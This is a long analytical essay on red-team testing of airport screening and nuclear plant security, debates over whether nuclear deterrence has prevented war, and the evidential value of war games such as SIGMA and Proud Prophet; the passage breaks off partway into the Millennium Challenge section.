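Until the attacks of September 2001, airlines ran the checkpoints at American airports and the FAA supervised them. The FAA also had a small red team that staged undercover attacks. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time and that superiors had ordered it not to write up some of its findings (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, 2003). Salon (2004) gives a similar success rate for the team of Steve Elson, another former member. According to The Village Voice, 446 of 450 attempts at San Francisco had succeeded by 1998. At Frankfurt in 1996, the testers got through all 13 times, and the FAA's security chief ordered them to end the mission. Dzakovic bypassed his supervisors and warned the FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, of a possible wave of attacks.

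Most of this comes from former members with a grievance. Dzakovic alleged that officials had suppressed findings that made the airlines look bad. As he recounts in *The Paul Revere Forum*, the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, found a substantial likelihood that he was right and ordered an investigation in February 2002. That finding did not establish that his allegation was true. Still, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a summary of Micah Zenko's book on red teams, also describes FAA leaders as ignoring the findings.

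Acting on the findings might not have prevented the attacks. The rules in 2001 let passengers carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so a checkpoint that caught every gun and bomb might still have let the hijackers through.

### Airport screening after 2001

The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the checkpoints. In 2015, according to press accounts of classified results, undercover testers got fake weapons and explosives past its screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. If those attempts were a fair sample, the true failure rate was between 88% and 99%. The testers worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department. He told Congress that the result surprised nobody at TSA, because the agency's own tests had shown much the same (Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*). TSA evidently already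 had the feedback but had not managed to fix the problem.

After another round of tests in 2017, International Airport Review cited an anonymous source who put the failure rate at about 80%. Screeners may have improved since the earlier round, or the tests may have been easier.

Who runs a test also affects the result. TSA had headquarters teams and local airport staff run the same test scenarios, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared the results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) covers about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. At checkpoints, local testers recorded higher detection rates than headquarters teams in every six-month period, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for trustworthy data. For checked baggage, the two sets of results agreed well enough.

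Screeners passed every locally run test that GAO's auditors watched, but failed many of those run by headquarters. The auditors saw some likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams also assembled their own dummy bombs, some of which were presumably easier to spot than others.

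Even outside testers can lose the advantage of surprise. Defense Daily reported that when the inspector general tested access to secure areas in 2006, TSA officials circulated an email that warned airports about the testers' methods and described one of the testers.

GAO also tracked what happened to the weaknesses testers found. TSA had set up an agency-wide process for fixing them in 2015, and its inspectors had submitted nine. By September 2018 the process had resolved none of them, though TSA had closed one after two years because the office concerned had changed its policy. Three had waited between four and seven months for anyone to take charge. Officials blamed staff and leadership changes and the difficulty of the problems, and they had taken interim precautions in some cases. But GAO had warned in 2008 that TSA had no systematic way of acting on its testers' recommendations.

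TSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations in 2019. It now has to put someone in charge of each weakness within 60 days, review progress every quarter and refer overdue cases to its top leadership. It also decided that its old test results were too unreliable to support national conclusions, and in March 2020 it started a new programme with specially trained teams and standard test items. GAO has marked every recommendation as implemented, which shows that TSA adopted the procedures but not that it fixes weaknesses any faster.

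The new procedures couldn't help TSA's leaders act on a finding they weren't allowed to see. In 2025 the inspector general tested checkpoints again, and investigators questioned whether the scanners could detect threats hidden in shoes, which passengers no longer had to take off. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership (CBS News' *A security warning, buried*). Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, testified that it had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general replied that he had received no evidence of this, and the recommendations were still "open and unresolved". The department disputes the claims about the shoe policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

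### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to test the guards at nuclear power plants with a mock attack at least once every three years. The attack must simulate, as far as practical, the "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers, weapons and tactics that a plant must be able to defeat.

The NRC describes how an inspection worked until the end of 2025. Inspectors first spent a week at the plant touring the site, studying its defences and playing out attacks on a model. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from military special forces. The attackers rehearsed for the next two weeks, during which the plant could object to anything it thought unrealistic or beyond the official threat. In the final week the attackers tried to reach and "destroy" a target set, a combination of equipment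 whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. Both sides used laser equipment and blanks. A second guard force stayed out of the exercise and protected the plant.

NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the scores for 2025, including those for one fuel plant:

| Score | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
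| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed the whole target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Problems with the exercise made it impossible to judge | 0 |

Between 2018 and 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises, never more than two a year. In an earlier version of the programme, 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 (47%) had failed, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. That count comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, which is highly critical of the regulator. The 47% is a share of plants, so it isn't directly comparable with the 6% of exercises that failed in 2025. But if each exercise had a 6% chance of failure, only about 12% of plants would fail at least one of two exercises.

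So either the guards improved a lot or the tests got easier. The NRC credits better training, barriers and surveillance, and plants had strong reasons to invest in all three after 2001. But the plants also know when each mock attack is coming, and the industry manages both teams of mock attackers. One belongs to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, and two power companies manage the other. The NRC's inspectors and military advisers supervise both teams to guard against conflicts of interest. The details of each exercise are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the scenarios have stayed equally hard.

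After a failure, the plant takes any necessary temporary precautions and develops a permanent fix, which inspectors can check later. The NRC also issues a formal finding. Every failure since 2018 has received the lowest rating, "very low security significance", although in each one the mock attackers would have destroyed enough equipment to threaten the reactor core or the spent fuel. The exercises have still led to some practical changes. For example, inspectors noticed that guards were at risk of shooting each other and told plants to improve how guards move and identify targets. NRC staff say the exercises still expose weaknesses that reading a plant's security plans would not reveal.

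*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) sets out large changes that the commissioners approved in April 2026. Plants may now take a bigger part in writing the scenarios, and the NRC will describe results in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. After 2028, the NRC plans to stop running the attacks and instead observe one exercise that each plant runs itself.

*Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) gives the staff's reasons for the changes. Pauses and simulations can distort an exercise's result, and the labels "effective" and "ineffective" have encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. Under the plan, a failed exercise would no longer count as a violation in itself. This has some merit, because pilots report near misses more freely when they don't expect punishment. But aviation's reporting system relies on pilots to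 report things nobody else saw, whereas NRC inspectors watch the mock attack themselves.

King also admits that the public may doubt the independence of tests that plants help design. The airport results suggest that this doubt is justified, because local testers who stood to gain from good scores reported better ones. NRC replies that it will still review and approve the scenarios. Its staff also plan to limit how many elements of the official threat one scenario can combine, using a scoring system that the industry is developing. They will also stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, although real attackers would be bound by neither restriction.

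The commissioners want the NRC to tighten its oversight if performance declines significantly. But a decline will be harder to notice because the staff's plan would remove the counts of effective and ineffective exercises from the annual report to Congress.

### The Red Cell and the house in Abbottabad

A red team questions other people's conclusions, whereas analysts using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses question their own. Days after the attacks of September 2001, CIA director George Tenet set up a small unit called the Red Cell to write alternative analysis. According to the Council on Foreign Relations summary of Zenko's book, Tenet wanted the unit to tell him things that others didn't and to make senior officials uncomfortable.

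There is little public evidence that the Red Cell changed particular decisions. It already existed in 2002, when the agencies wrote their mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, so having such a unit was not enough to prevent a bad consensus. Its papers are also as hard to score as the Bank of England's scenarios, because a warning about an unlikely danger may be worth reading even if the danger never occurs.

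More is known about the reviews that preceded the raid on Osama bin Laden in May 2011. CIA analysts thought he was probably living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. HuffPost recounts that their superiors told them to start again and argue the opposite, and brought in analysts from other agencies to look for flaws. Zenko's book also covers these reviews. By that spring, estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing, even misleading.

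Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that officials can always condense such a range of estimates into one number. For example, a president who gave equal weight to estimates of 40% and 95% should act as if the chance were 67.5%. The reviewers were all judging much the same evidence, so they disagreed because they read it differently, and another review could not have corrected a fault in the evidence.

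Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. The reviews exposed doubts but did not stop the operation, and nobody can tell whether Obama would have decided differently without them. The outcome is also weak evidence about who judged best. An analyst who said 95% gave it only about 2.4 times the probability that one who said 40% did, so it doesn't show that the sceptics reasoned badly.

### Which findings led to repairs

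TSA fixed some weaknesses much more readily than the nine that stalled. In early 2016 the office that ran the airport tests analysed the results for X-ray screening and tried a new procedure that had passengers put electronics larger than a phone in a separate bin. Screeners in the trial detected more threats, and TSA adopted the procedure nationwide. Between May 2015 and June 2019, TSA also used covert tests and reports of new threats to identify 62 risks that might call for different training. It changed the training for 56 of them, according to HSToday.

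TSA could change its training and checkpoint procedures by itself, with little new equipment. Fixing the weaknesses that stalled often required several offices to cooperate, and some fixes required new technology. Before 2001, the FAA's testers depended on managers who would have had to impose costs and delays on the airlines to fix the problems they found. In 2025, the department withheld a finding from the agency that had to act on it. The operator of a nuclear plant, by contrast, employs or hires its own guards, learns the result of a test at once, and is legally required to correct any failures.

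In these cases, repairs followed when a finding reached someone who had the authority and a reason to act, and the money for the repair. The comparison can't separate the effects of these conditions from those of the problem's difficulty. Weaknesses that are cheap to fix probably get fixed under almost any system, so TSA's 60-day rule may do little for the expensive ones.

Counting repairs can also mislead, because a changed training course is not evidence that screeners find more bombs. The reported failure rate was about 80% in 2017, two years after TSA began revising its courses. The trial of the electronics procedure is better evidence because TSA measured detection under the new procedure before adopting it everywhere. GAO notes that TSA's inspectors may retest a weakness after the agency has closed it, but only in some cases.

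## Whether the absence of nuclear war shows that deterrence works

No experiment can show whether threats prevent nuclear war, whereas mock attacks can test the guards at American nuclear plants. The main evidence about nuclear deterrence is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Eighty years without nuclear war is barely enough to distinguish a small yearly risk from one twice as large, so researchers have also studied conventional wars, crises and false alarms.

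### The long peace and its rival explanations

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote of a "long peace". International Policy Digest quotes him as saying that the Cold War had produced the twentieth century's longest period of stability among the great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled over Berlin and Cuba and fought each other's allies, but never went to war with each other. Gaddis credited nuclear weapons and several other causes, including the satellites that let each side watch the other's forces.

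The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave nuclear weapons a larger role in explaining the absence of major war. Before 1945, a government with the stronger army could hope to win a war with tolerable losses. Against a nuclear power, even a winning attacker may lose its cities, and a small chance of that outweighs almost anything it could gain. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his conclusion that "the probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero".

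John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, replied in 1988 that the bomb could have prevented a world war only if one would have happened without it, and he saw little reason to think so. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and few who remembered it wanted another. The First World War had been terrible too, but several powers came out of it wanting more territory, whereas after 1945 the only two countries able to start a world war were the main victors, and both were fairly content with what they had. Soviet ideology also favoured subversion and revolution over all-out war.

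Mueller also thought American industry was a deterrent by itself. The United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks during the war, so Stalin knew what its factories could do. Even if his army had overrun Western Europe, he couldn't have stopped the Americans from arming for a long war, as they had after 1941. Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from the 50th floor and another conventional world war to jumping from the 5th. The higher jump is more frightening, but hardly anyone who is content with life would make either.

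Mueller's argument has a weakness that he partly exposes himself. He notes that the governments that started both world wars expected to avoid a long war of attrition. Governments facing only a conventional threat can still hope for that. *The Interplay Between the International System and the Global Nuclear Order* argues that nuclear weapons removed this hope, because nobody could doubt their effects or expect to escape them with a clever plan. Mueller answers that both sides learned from the Korean War how easily a limited conflict can grow. He also concedes that nuclear weapons might be useful insurance against another Hitler.

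Waltz and Mueller could both be right about the Cold War. Nuclear weapons may have been enough to keep the peace on their own, and so may the other causes together. In that case, nobody could tell from the peace itself which of the causes a government could safely give up.

Trade is a poor explanation for this peace, since the superpowers traded little with each other. Gaddis even thought their economic independence had helped keep the peace. Trade's effect on war in general is not well established either. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier study of trade and military disputes, using full-scale war as the outcome instead, and found no clear effect of trade.

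The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks scholars have neglected the role of luck. He calls an outcome lucky if it did not result from anyone's control, for example when safeguards failed but no harm followed. Some evidence of luck takes decades to emerge. American officials learned only in 1992 that Soviet troops in Cuba had possessed short-range nuclear weapons during the 1962 missile crisis, when the Pentagon was preparing to invade the island. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the crisis, later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war.

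### How long the peace would have to last

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset explains a test he first published in 2018. He assumed that nothing about war had changed since 1823 and asked how often something like the long peace would appear by chance.

His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. For wars with more than about 7,000 deaths, the sizes fit a power law:

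probability of a war with x deaths ∝ x^(−1.53)

Under this formula, about 30% of the wars that kill at least 10,000 people kill at least 100,000, and about 30% of those kill at least a million. A few enormous wars therefore largely determine the average, and decades can pass between them even if the underlying risk hasn't changed.

Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. To test whether chance could easily produce this difference, he kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, as in 1940–2003. The lower rate would have to continue for roughly another century to reach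 the usual standard of statistical significance. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would reach that standard only a few decades sooner. In an interview with Nautilus, *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset said that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might need less time.

The 62% figure is the chance of finding such a stretch anywhere in the record. Someone who had singled out the nuclear age in advance could fairly test those years alone. At the average rate, about 34 wars would begin in 64 years. If each has a one-in-four chance of being large, the probability of five or fewer large ones is about 11%. That is more suggestive, but it still doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. Counting from 1940 also makes the period look more peaceful, because it leaves out the world war that began in 1939.

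Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used much the same data but modelled wars of every size instead of concentrating on the largest. They found evidence of a change for the better, most likely in 1950. That fits the case for deterrence, because the Soviet Union had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. But the Western allies founded NATO in the same year, and much of Europe was still recovering from the Second World War, so the date isn't enough to separate deterrence from these other possible causes.

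Researchers who divide deaths by world population tend to find a steeper decline. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it makes almost any series of wars look more peaceful. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no long-term decline. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?* reports his estimate that, at a rate of 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that a war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle.

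These tests have limited bearing on Waltz's claim, which is about the small number of pairs of countries that both have nuclear weapons. Clauset's results suggest that war in general has not changed dramatically, but most wars in his data involve countries without nuclear weapons.

### Comparing pairs of countries

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, studied pairs of countries year by year. He found that war was less likely when both countries had nuclear weapons and more likely when only one did. He estimated that two nuclear-armed countries were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight each other.

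Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation*, traced this figure to a computational error. Models of this kind estimate a number b such that the odds of war between two countries are multiplied by e^b if both have nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus's data recorded no war between two nuclear powers. When a category contains no wars, making b more negative always improves the fit slightly, so there is no best value and the software eventually stops searching. A reduction of 2.7 million times corresponds to a b of about −14.8, which reflects where the software stopped more than the effect of nuclear weapons on war.

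In their full re-analysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller used methods better suited to such data and accounted for earlier conflict between the countries. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were not significantly less likely than other pairs to go to war. However, there are too few cases to rule out a large effect of nuclear weapons.

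*No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1954 and 2010, with a combined 1,115 years of observation. They fought one war by the usual standard of 1,000 battle deaths, between India and Pakistan at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999. Without nuclear weapons, we would expect about one war if each pair fought once every 1,000 years on average, and about eleven if each pair fought once every 100 years. Nuclear weapons look extremely effective under the second assumption but not under the first.

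Most of the argument is therefore about which countries to compare nuclear-armed countries with. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale, the average level of conflict is 0.25 for nuclear pairs and 0.01 for pairs without nuclear weapons. But countries with dangerous enemies are more likely to build a bomb, and the 13,813 non-nuclear pairs include many, like Tanzania and Turkey, that have little reason to fight. Conflict also varies widely among the nuclear pairs. India and Pakistan average 3.54, while 25 of the 44 pairs, including Britain and France, had no recorded conflict.

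Bailo and Goldsmith tested the stability–instability paradox, the idea that when neither side expects a nuclear war, both feel safer fighting smaller ones. They studied three hostile pairs of countries: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. To estimate what would have happened to each pair without the nuclear weapons, they combined other pairs into a composite with a similar history before the weapons arrived. Only one of the three pairs had the extra conventional conflict that the paradox predicts.

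Nuclear weapons may also change how countries fight. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. If they do this instead of fighting directly, as terrorists switched from hijackings to other attacks after airports installed metal detectors, a count of direct wars would overstate the benefit of deterrence.

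### Which threats count as successes

Other researchers counted threats instead of wars. In 1984 Paul Huth and Bruce Russett listed 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one country seemed ready to attack another and a third threatened to defend the target, and judged that deterrence had succeeded in 31. Most of these cases did not involve nuclear weapons, but researchers could use them to study what makes threats work.

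Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein went through the same cases in 1990 and accepted only about ten. They required evidence that the attacker had seriously intended to use force and that the defender had tried to prevent it. In many cases they found no such intention, which would mean there was nothing to deter.

Huth and Russett defended their list. A looser rule has some merit, because a threat can also stop a leader who is still undecided, and a leader who drops the idea of attacking may leave no record of it. But under the looser rule, bluffs also count as successes. Specialists who read the same history disagree about roughly four-fifths of the cases, so a success rate calculated from either list deserves little confidence.

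The political scientist James Fearon showed that even a perfectly coded list could mislead. Governments usually know whether a country has powerful friends before they threaten it. If protection looks strong, most potential attackers never start a crisis, and the few who do are unusually determined. Here is an invented example with 100 governments that would like to attack a small country, first without a nuclear ally to protect it and then with one:

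| | No nuclear ally | Nuclear ally |
|---|---|---|
| Start a crisis | 50 | 10 |
| Back down after a threat | 30 | 4 |
| Attack | 20 | 6 |
| Success rate in crises | 60% | 40% |

The alliance prevents 14 attacks, yet deterrence seems to work less well with the alliance than without it. Fearon used this reasoning to explain why threats on behalf of formal allies seemed less likely to succeed in Huth and Russett's data.

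A defender of deterrence could use this argument to excuse any failure by pointing to crises that never began. But the argument also implies that strong, visible protection should reduce the number of crises. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and adjusted for two possible selection effects. It found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Perhaps nuclear states are challenged less often but start more crises themselves. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, which re-analyses Bell and Miller's data, finds that nuclear states are less likely to become targets in disputes. These results fit a moderate deterrent effect better than Waltz's claim of a near-zero chance of war.

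### A false alarm during the Cuban crisis

Near misses are more common than nuclear wars, so they might provide better data. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records for near misses to test two theories of dangerous technology. According to one, good organisations can make it very safe through backups, training and learning from mistakes. According to the other, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where parts interact in complicated ways and there is little time to intervene. Sagan thought American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because their safety record looked so good.

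One of his cases happened on 28 October 1962. The United States had few radars that could detect a missile from Cuba, so during the crisis the air force hurriedly turned several towards the island, including one at Moorestown, New Jersey. Shortly before 9 a.m., the Moorestown operators reported a missile launch from Cuba to the North American air defence headquarters. They expected the missile to hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02.

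Nothing exploded. Someone at Moorestown had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, which confused the operators. Other radars that should have checked the report were not operating. The unit that normally warned Moorestown about satellites had been given other work because of the crisis. At almost the same time, Radio Moscow was broadcasting the Soviet decision to withdraw the missiles.

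Sagan took such cases as support for Perrow. The emergency radar system, itself a safeguard, produced the false alarm. The checks that should have caught the error failed together because the crisis had disrupted them all. On this reading, the operators learned that the alarm was false mainly because the predicted time passed.

Someone who trusts the safeguards can reply that nobody launched anything. A single missile heading for Florida would have been a strange way for a Soviet attack to begin, so commanders had good reason to wait when they received the report. Their reluctance to start a war on doubtful evidence may be the most important safeguard. The incident is good evidence that several planned checks could fail at once, but weaker evidence about how close the world came to war, because nobody knows what the commanders would have done if a second report had arrived.

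Counting more incidents doesn't remove this difficulty. If there were 60 incidents, the chance of getting through all of them without nuclear war would be about 55% if each carried a 1% risk, and about 99% if each carried a 0.01% risk. Surviving all 60 therefore favours the lower estimate by only 1.8 to 1, even though the two estimates differ a hundredfold. Researchers also know more about American incidents than about those in more secretive countries, so the known cases are not a fair sample.

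### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

The engineer Martin Hellman argued that scientific bodies should estimate how often deterrence is likely to fail. According to Johns Hopkins APL, his proposal eventually led Congress to order a study. Scouras, a member of the study committee, has written that existing assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

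The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that there is little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war. Analysts can use near misses, war games and models, but they must fill the gaps with assumptions and expert judgement, and often they have only expert judgement. The experts disagree even about basic questions, such as whether adding nuclear weapons or improving missile defences raises or lowers the risk. Unlike the risk of an earthquake, the risk of nuclear war also changes as governments respond to each other's precautions.

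The committee therefore doubted the value of a single overall number, which it thought might have "little or no policy relevance", and preferred to compare options. An official may be able to judge that a new warning system would reduce the chance of a mistaken launch without knowing whether that chance is 1% or 0.01% a year. This is sensible advice, but deciding how much to spend on the system, or whether to rely on nuclear deterrence at all, still requires some idea of how large the risk is.

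The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) is somewhat more hopeful about numerical forecasts. It suggests that forecasts could help analysts find out why they disagree about escalation, even though the only wartime use of nuclear weapons, in 1945, may be a poor guide to the present. Forecasters could predict smaller events whose outcomes are soon known, such as whether a clash will spread to new targets, but success at this would not prove that they can predict nuclear use.

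### India and Pakistan in 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist camps, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Over the next few days the two countries attacked each other's air bases with missiles and drones before agreeing to a ceasefire on 10 May.

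The National Academies committee had described a more dangerous path two years earlier. India might threaten a rapid invasion to deter terrorist attacks, Pakistan might threaten to use small nuclear weapons against the invaders, and India might then threaten full nuclear retaliation. In 2025 the fighting stopped well short of that path, and India did not send in its army.

Under its doctrine of full-spectrum deterrence, Pakistan claimed that its nuclear weapons would deter attacks of every size. The Indian strikes are strong evidence against that claim. IANS's *Pakistan's nuclear deterrence promises under scrutiny as conventional military build-up rises* (2026) summarises a report that calls the claim false and misleading, though IANS is an Indian news agency and the charge suits India. The Friday Times' *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium In South Asia?* (2026),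 a Pakistani commentary, uses the stability–instability paradox to explain the fighting.

Both interpretations are consistent with the belief that nuclear weapons kept the war small. India may have held back its army because it feared those weapons, or because a few days of strikes had already made its point. Scholars disagreed in the same way about India's restraint at Kargil in 1999. Bailo and Goldsmith quote one scholar who credits concern for world opinion and another who credits Pakistan's bomb, and they see no way to decide between the two explanations from the available evidence. The 2025 fighting killed far fewer than 1,000 soldiers, so it will not count as a war in a data set that uses the usual threshold.

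Indian deterrence did not obviously succeed either. Hindustan Times' *India needs a new deterrence doctrine* (2026) praises the strikes for showing that sponsoring terrorism has consequences, but concludes that Pakistan is apparently willing to risk another conflict. Bhatnagar (2026), in *One year after their brief war, how close are India and Pakistan to another conflict?*, found that trust remained low, partly because of official rhetoric.

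Other nuclear powers came under attack in June 2025. Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel after Israel attacked it. Neither Russia nor Israel responded with nuclear weapons. Mueller had already cited cases, such as Argentina's invasion of the British Falkland Islands in 1982, in which an opponent fought a nuclear power because it did not expect the conflict to become nuclear.

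In August 2025 Pakistan's government announced a new army command for conventional rockets and missiles, which would give it a way to answer limited strikes without using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

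## War games as evidence about nuclear crises

Strategists can't observe the war they plan for, so since the 1950s they have invented nuclear crises and asked people to manage them. These war games produce decisions, arguments and mistakes that researchers can study. The main reason to doubt this evidence is that people may behave differently when nothing real is at stake.

### How a crisis game runs

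Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming research at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told interviewer Jonathan Movroydis that a war game has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. In a typical political-military game, a Blue team plays the American government and a Red team in another room plays its opponent. A control group writes the scenario and gives each team the opening situation, such as a blockade of Berlin. Each team argues about what to do, then writes down its move. The control group compares the two moves, decides what happened, speaks for any allies or neutral countries, and moves the clock forward. After several rounds, the teams meet to debrief and learn what the other side was thinking. Schneider told The Record that she generally uses groups of four to six people, in roles such as head of state and minister of finance.

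RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US air force, began running war games about nuclear crises in the 1950s. Its mathematicians were already developing game theory, but game theory needs a list of each side's options and a value for every outcome, which nobody had for a nuclear crisis. People can start playing a war game without either. But the results depended on who played. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these early games, RAND's mathematicians were quick to use nuclear weapons while its social scientists held back.

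The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known argument for war games. He pointed out that people can't list the things that would never occur to them, however carefully they think. An opposing team that wants to win will do some of those things, and will misread signals that seemed obvious to the people who sent them. Schelling defended crisis games in a 1964 exchange of drafts with two RAND colleagues, Robert Levine and William Jones. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant.

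Schelling's argument is convincing, but it supports only a modest use of games. If Red makes a move Blue had never considered, Blue learns that the move is possible but not how likely a real opponent is to make it.

RAND's staff knew that games might differ from real crises. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, used three gaming experiments to compare decisions and escalation in the two. Some officials thought the resemblance was close. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, repeats a remark by the Pentagon official John McNaughton, who said during the Cuban missile crisis that it showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". McNaughton had experienced both, but he was judging how similar they felt, and a game that feels realistic can still end differently from a real crisis.

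### A warning about Vietnam

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a series of games called SIGMA on the war in Vietnam. The players in SIGMA II, held in September 1964, included some of the officials advising President Johnson on the war. Blue, the American team, bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the insurgents in the South. Red, the opposing team, responded by sending more troops south, and Blue ended up committing ground forces with no clear way to win.

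The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965 and landed marines the same month. By the end of the year it had more than 180,000 troops in South Vietnam, and North Vietnam had not given in. The war largely followed the course played out in the earlier game, but the United States had gone ahead with the policy despite the game's result.

Officials had some grounds for discounting the result. The control group had decided how much damage the bombing did, and Americans played the North Vietnamese leaders. Someone who believed in air power could say that the game only reflected its organisers' doubts. The game also showed how badly one option might go, but it didn't make the alternative, probably the loss of South Vietnam, any easier for Johnson to accept. There is also a selection effect in which games people remember. SIGMA is famous because its warning came true, and nobody has compared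 it with a full list of other games' warnings that didn't.

### Proud Prophet

In 1983 the Pentagon ran a much larger game called Proud Prophet, which simulated a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. Several hundred people took part, and Schelling directed the control group. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room, reports that the Pentagon has declassified the official report but blacked out much of it, including the findings. In one sentence that is still readable, the report concludes that signals one side thinks are simple and clear "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game".

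Most of the public story comes from the journalist William Langewiesche and from later accounts by participants Phillip Karber, who helped create the game, and Paul Bracken, who chronicled it. Karber and Bracken say that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the final decisions for Blue through stand-ins. The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn. When Soviet forces broke through NATO's lines, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells, expecting them to halt the advance. The Soviet side replied in kind. Both sides moved on to larger weapons and explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. The game ended in general nuclear war with half a billion dead.

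Bracken says that Weinberger and Vessey then discarded several ideas, including early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. If so, the game changed doctrine, but the public record contains little to confirm it. Until 1991, NATO formally kept the doctrine that Blue had followed. The game also can't explain President Reagan's conviction that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* shows that he said so in April 1982, more than a year before the game. The game more plausibly shook the confidence of Weinberger, who had signed secret guidance in March 1982 that accepted the idea of a long nuclear war. But Karber and Bracken have reason to remember the game as important, and until the findings are public nobody can check what the Pentagon changed because of it.

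The ending is also limited evidence about real leaders, because Blue was following NATO's written doctrine, whose last stage was a general nuclear attack, and Red was following Soviet plans as American experts understood them. The game gives good reason to think that the doctrine had no reliable stopping point, but it doesn't show that a president would have followed it to the end. Even if the players had chosen freely, a single game would not be strong evidence. If one expert thinks that limited nuclear use leads to general war 90% of the time and another thinks 30%, one game that ends in general war favours the first expert by only 3 to 1.

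### The fleet that came back

Millennium Challenge 2002, a non-nuclear war game, is the best-known example of a sponsor interfering with the result. StrategyPage (2002) reported that the Pentagon spent $250 million on three weeks of play to test its new ideas about warfare. These centred on linking forces by computer network, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, which represented a country like Iran.

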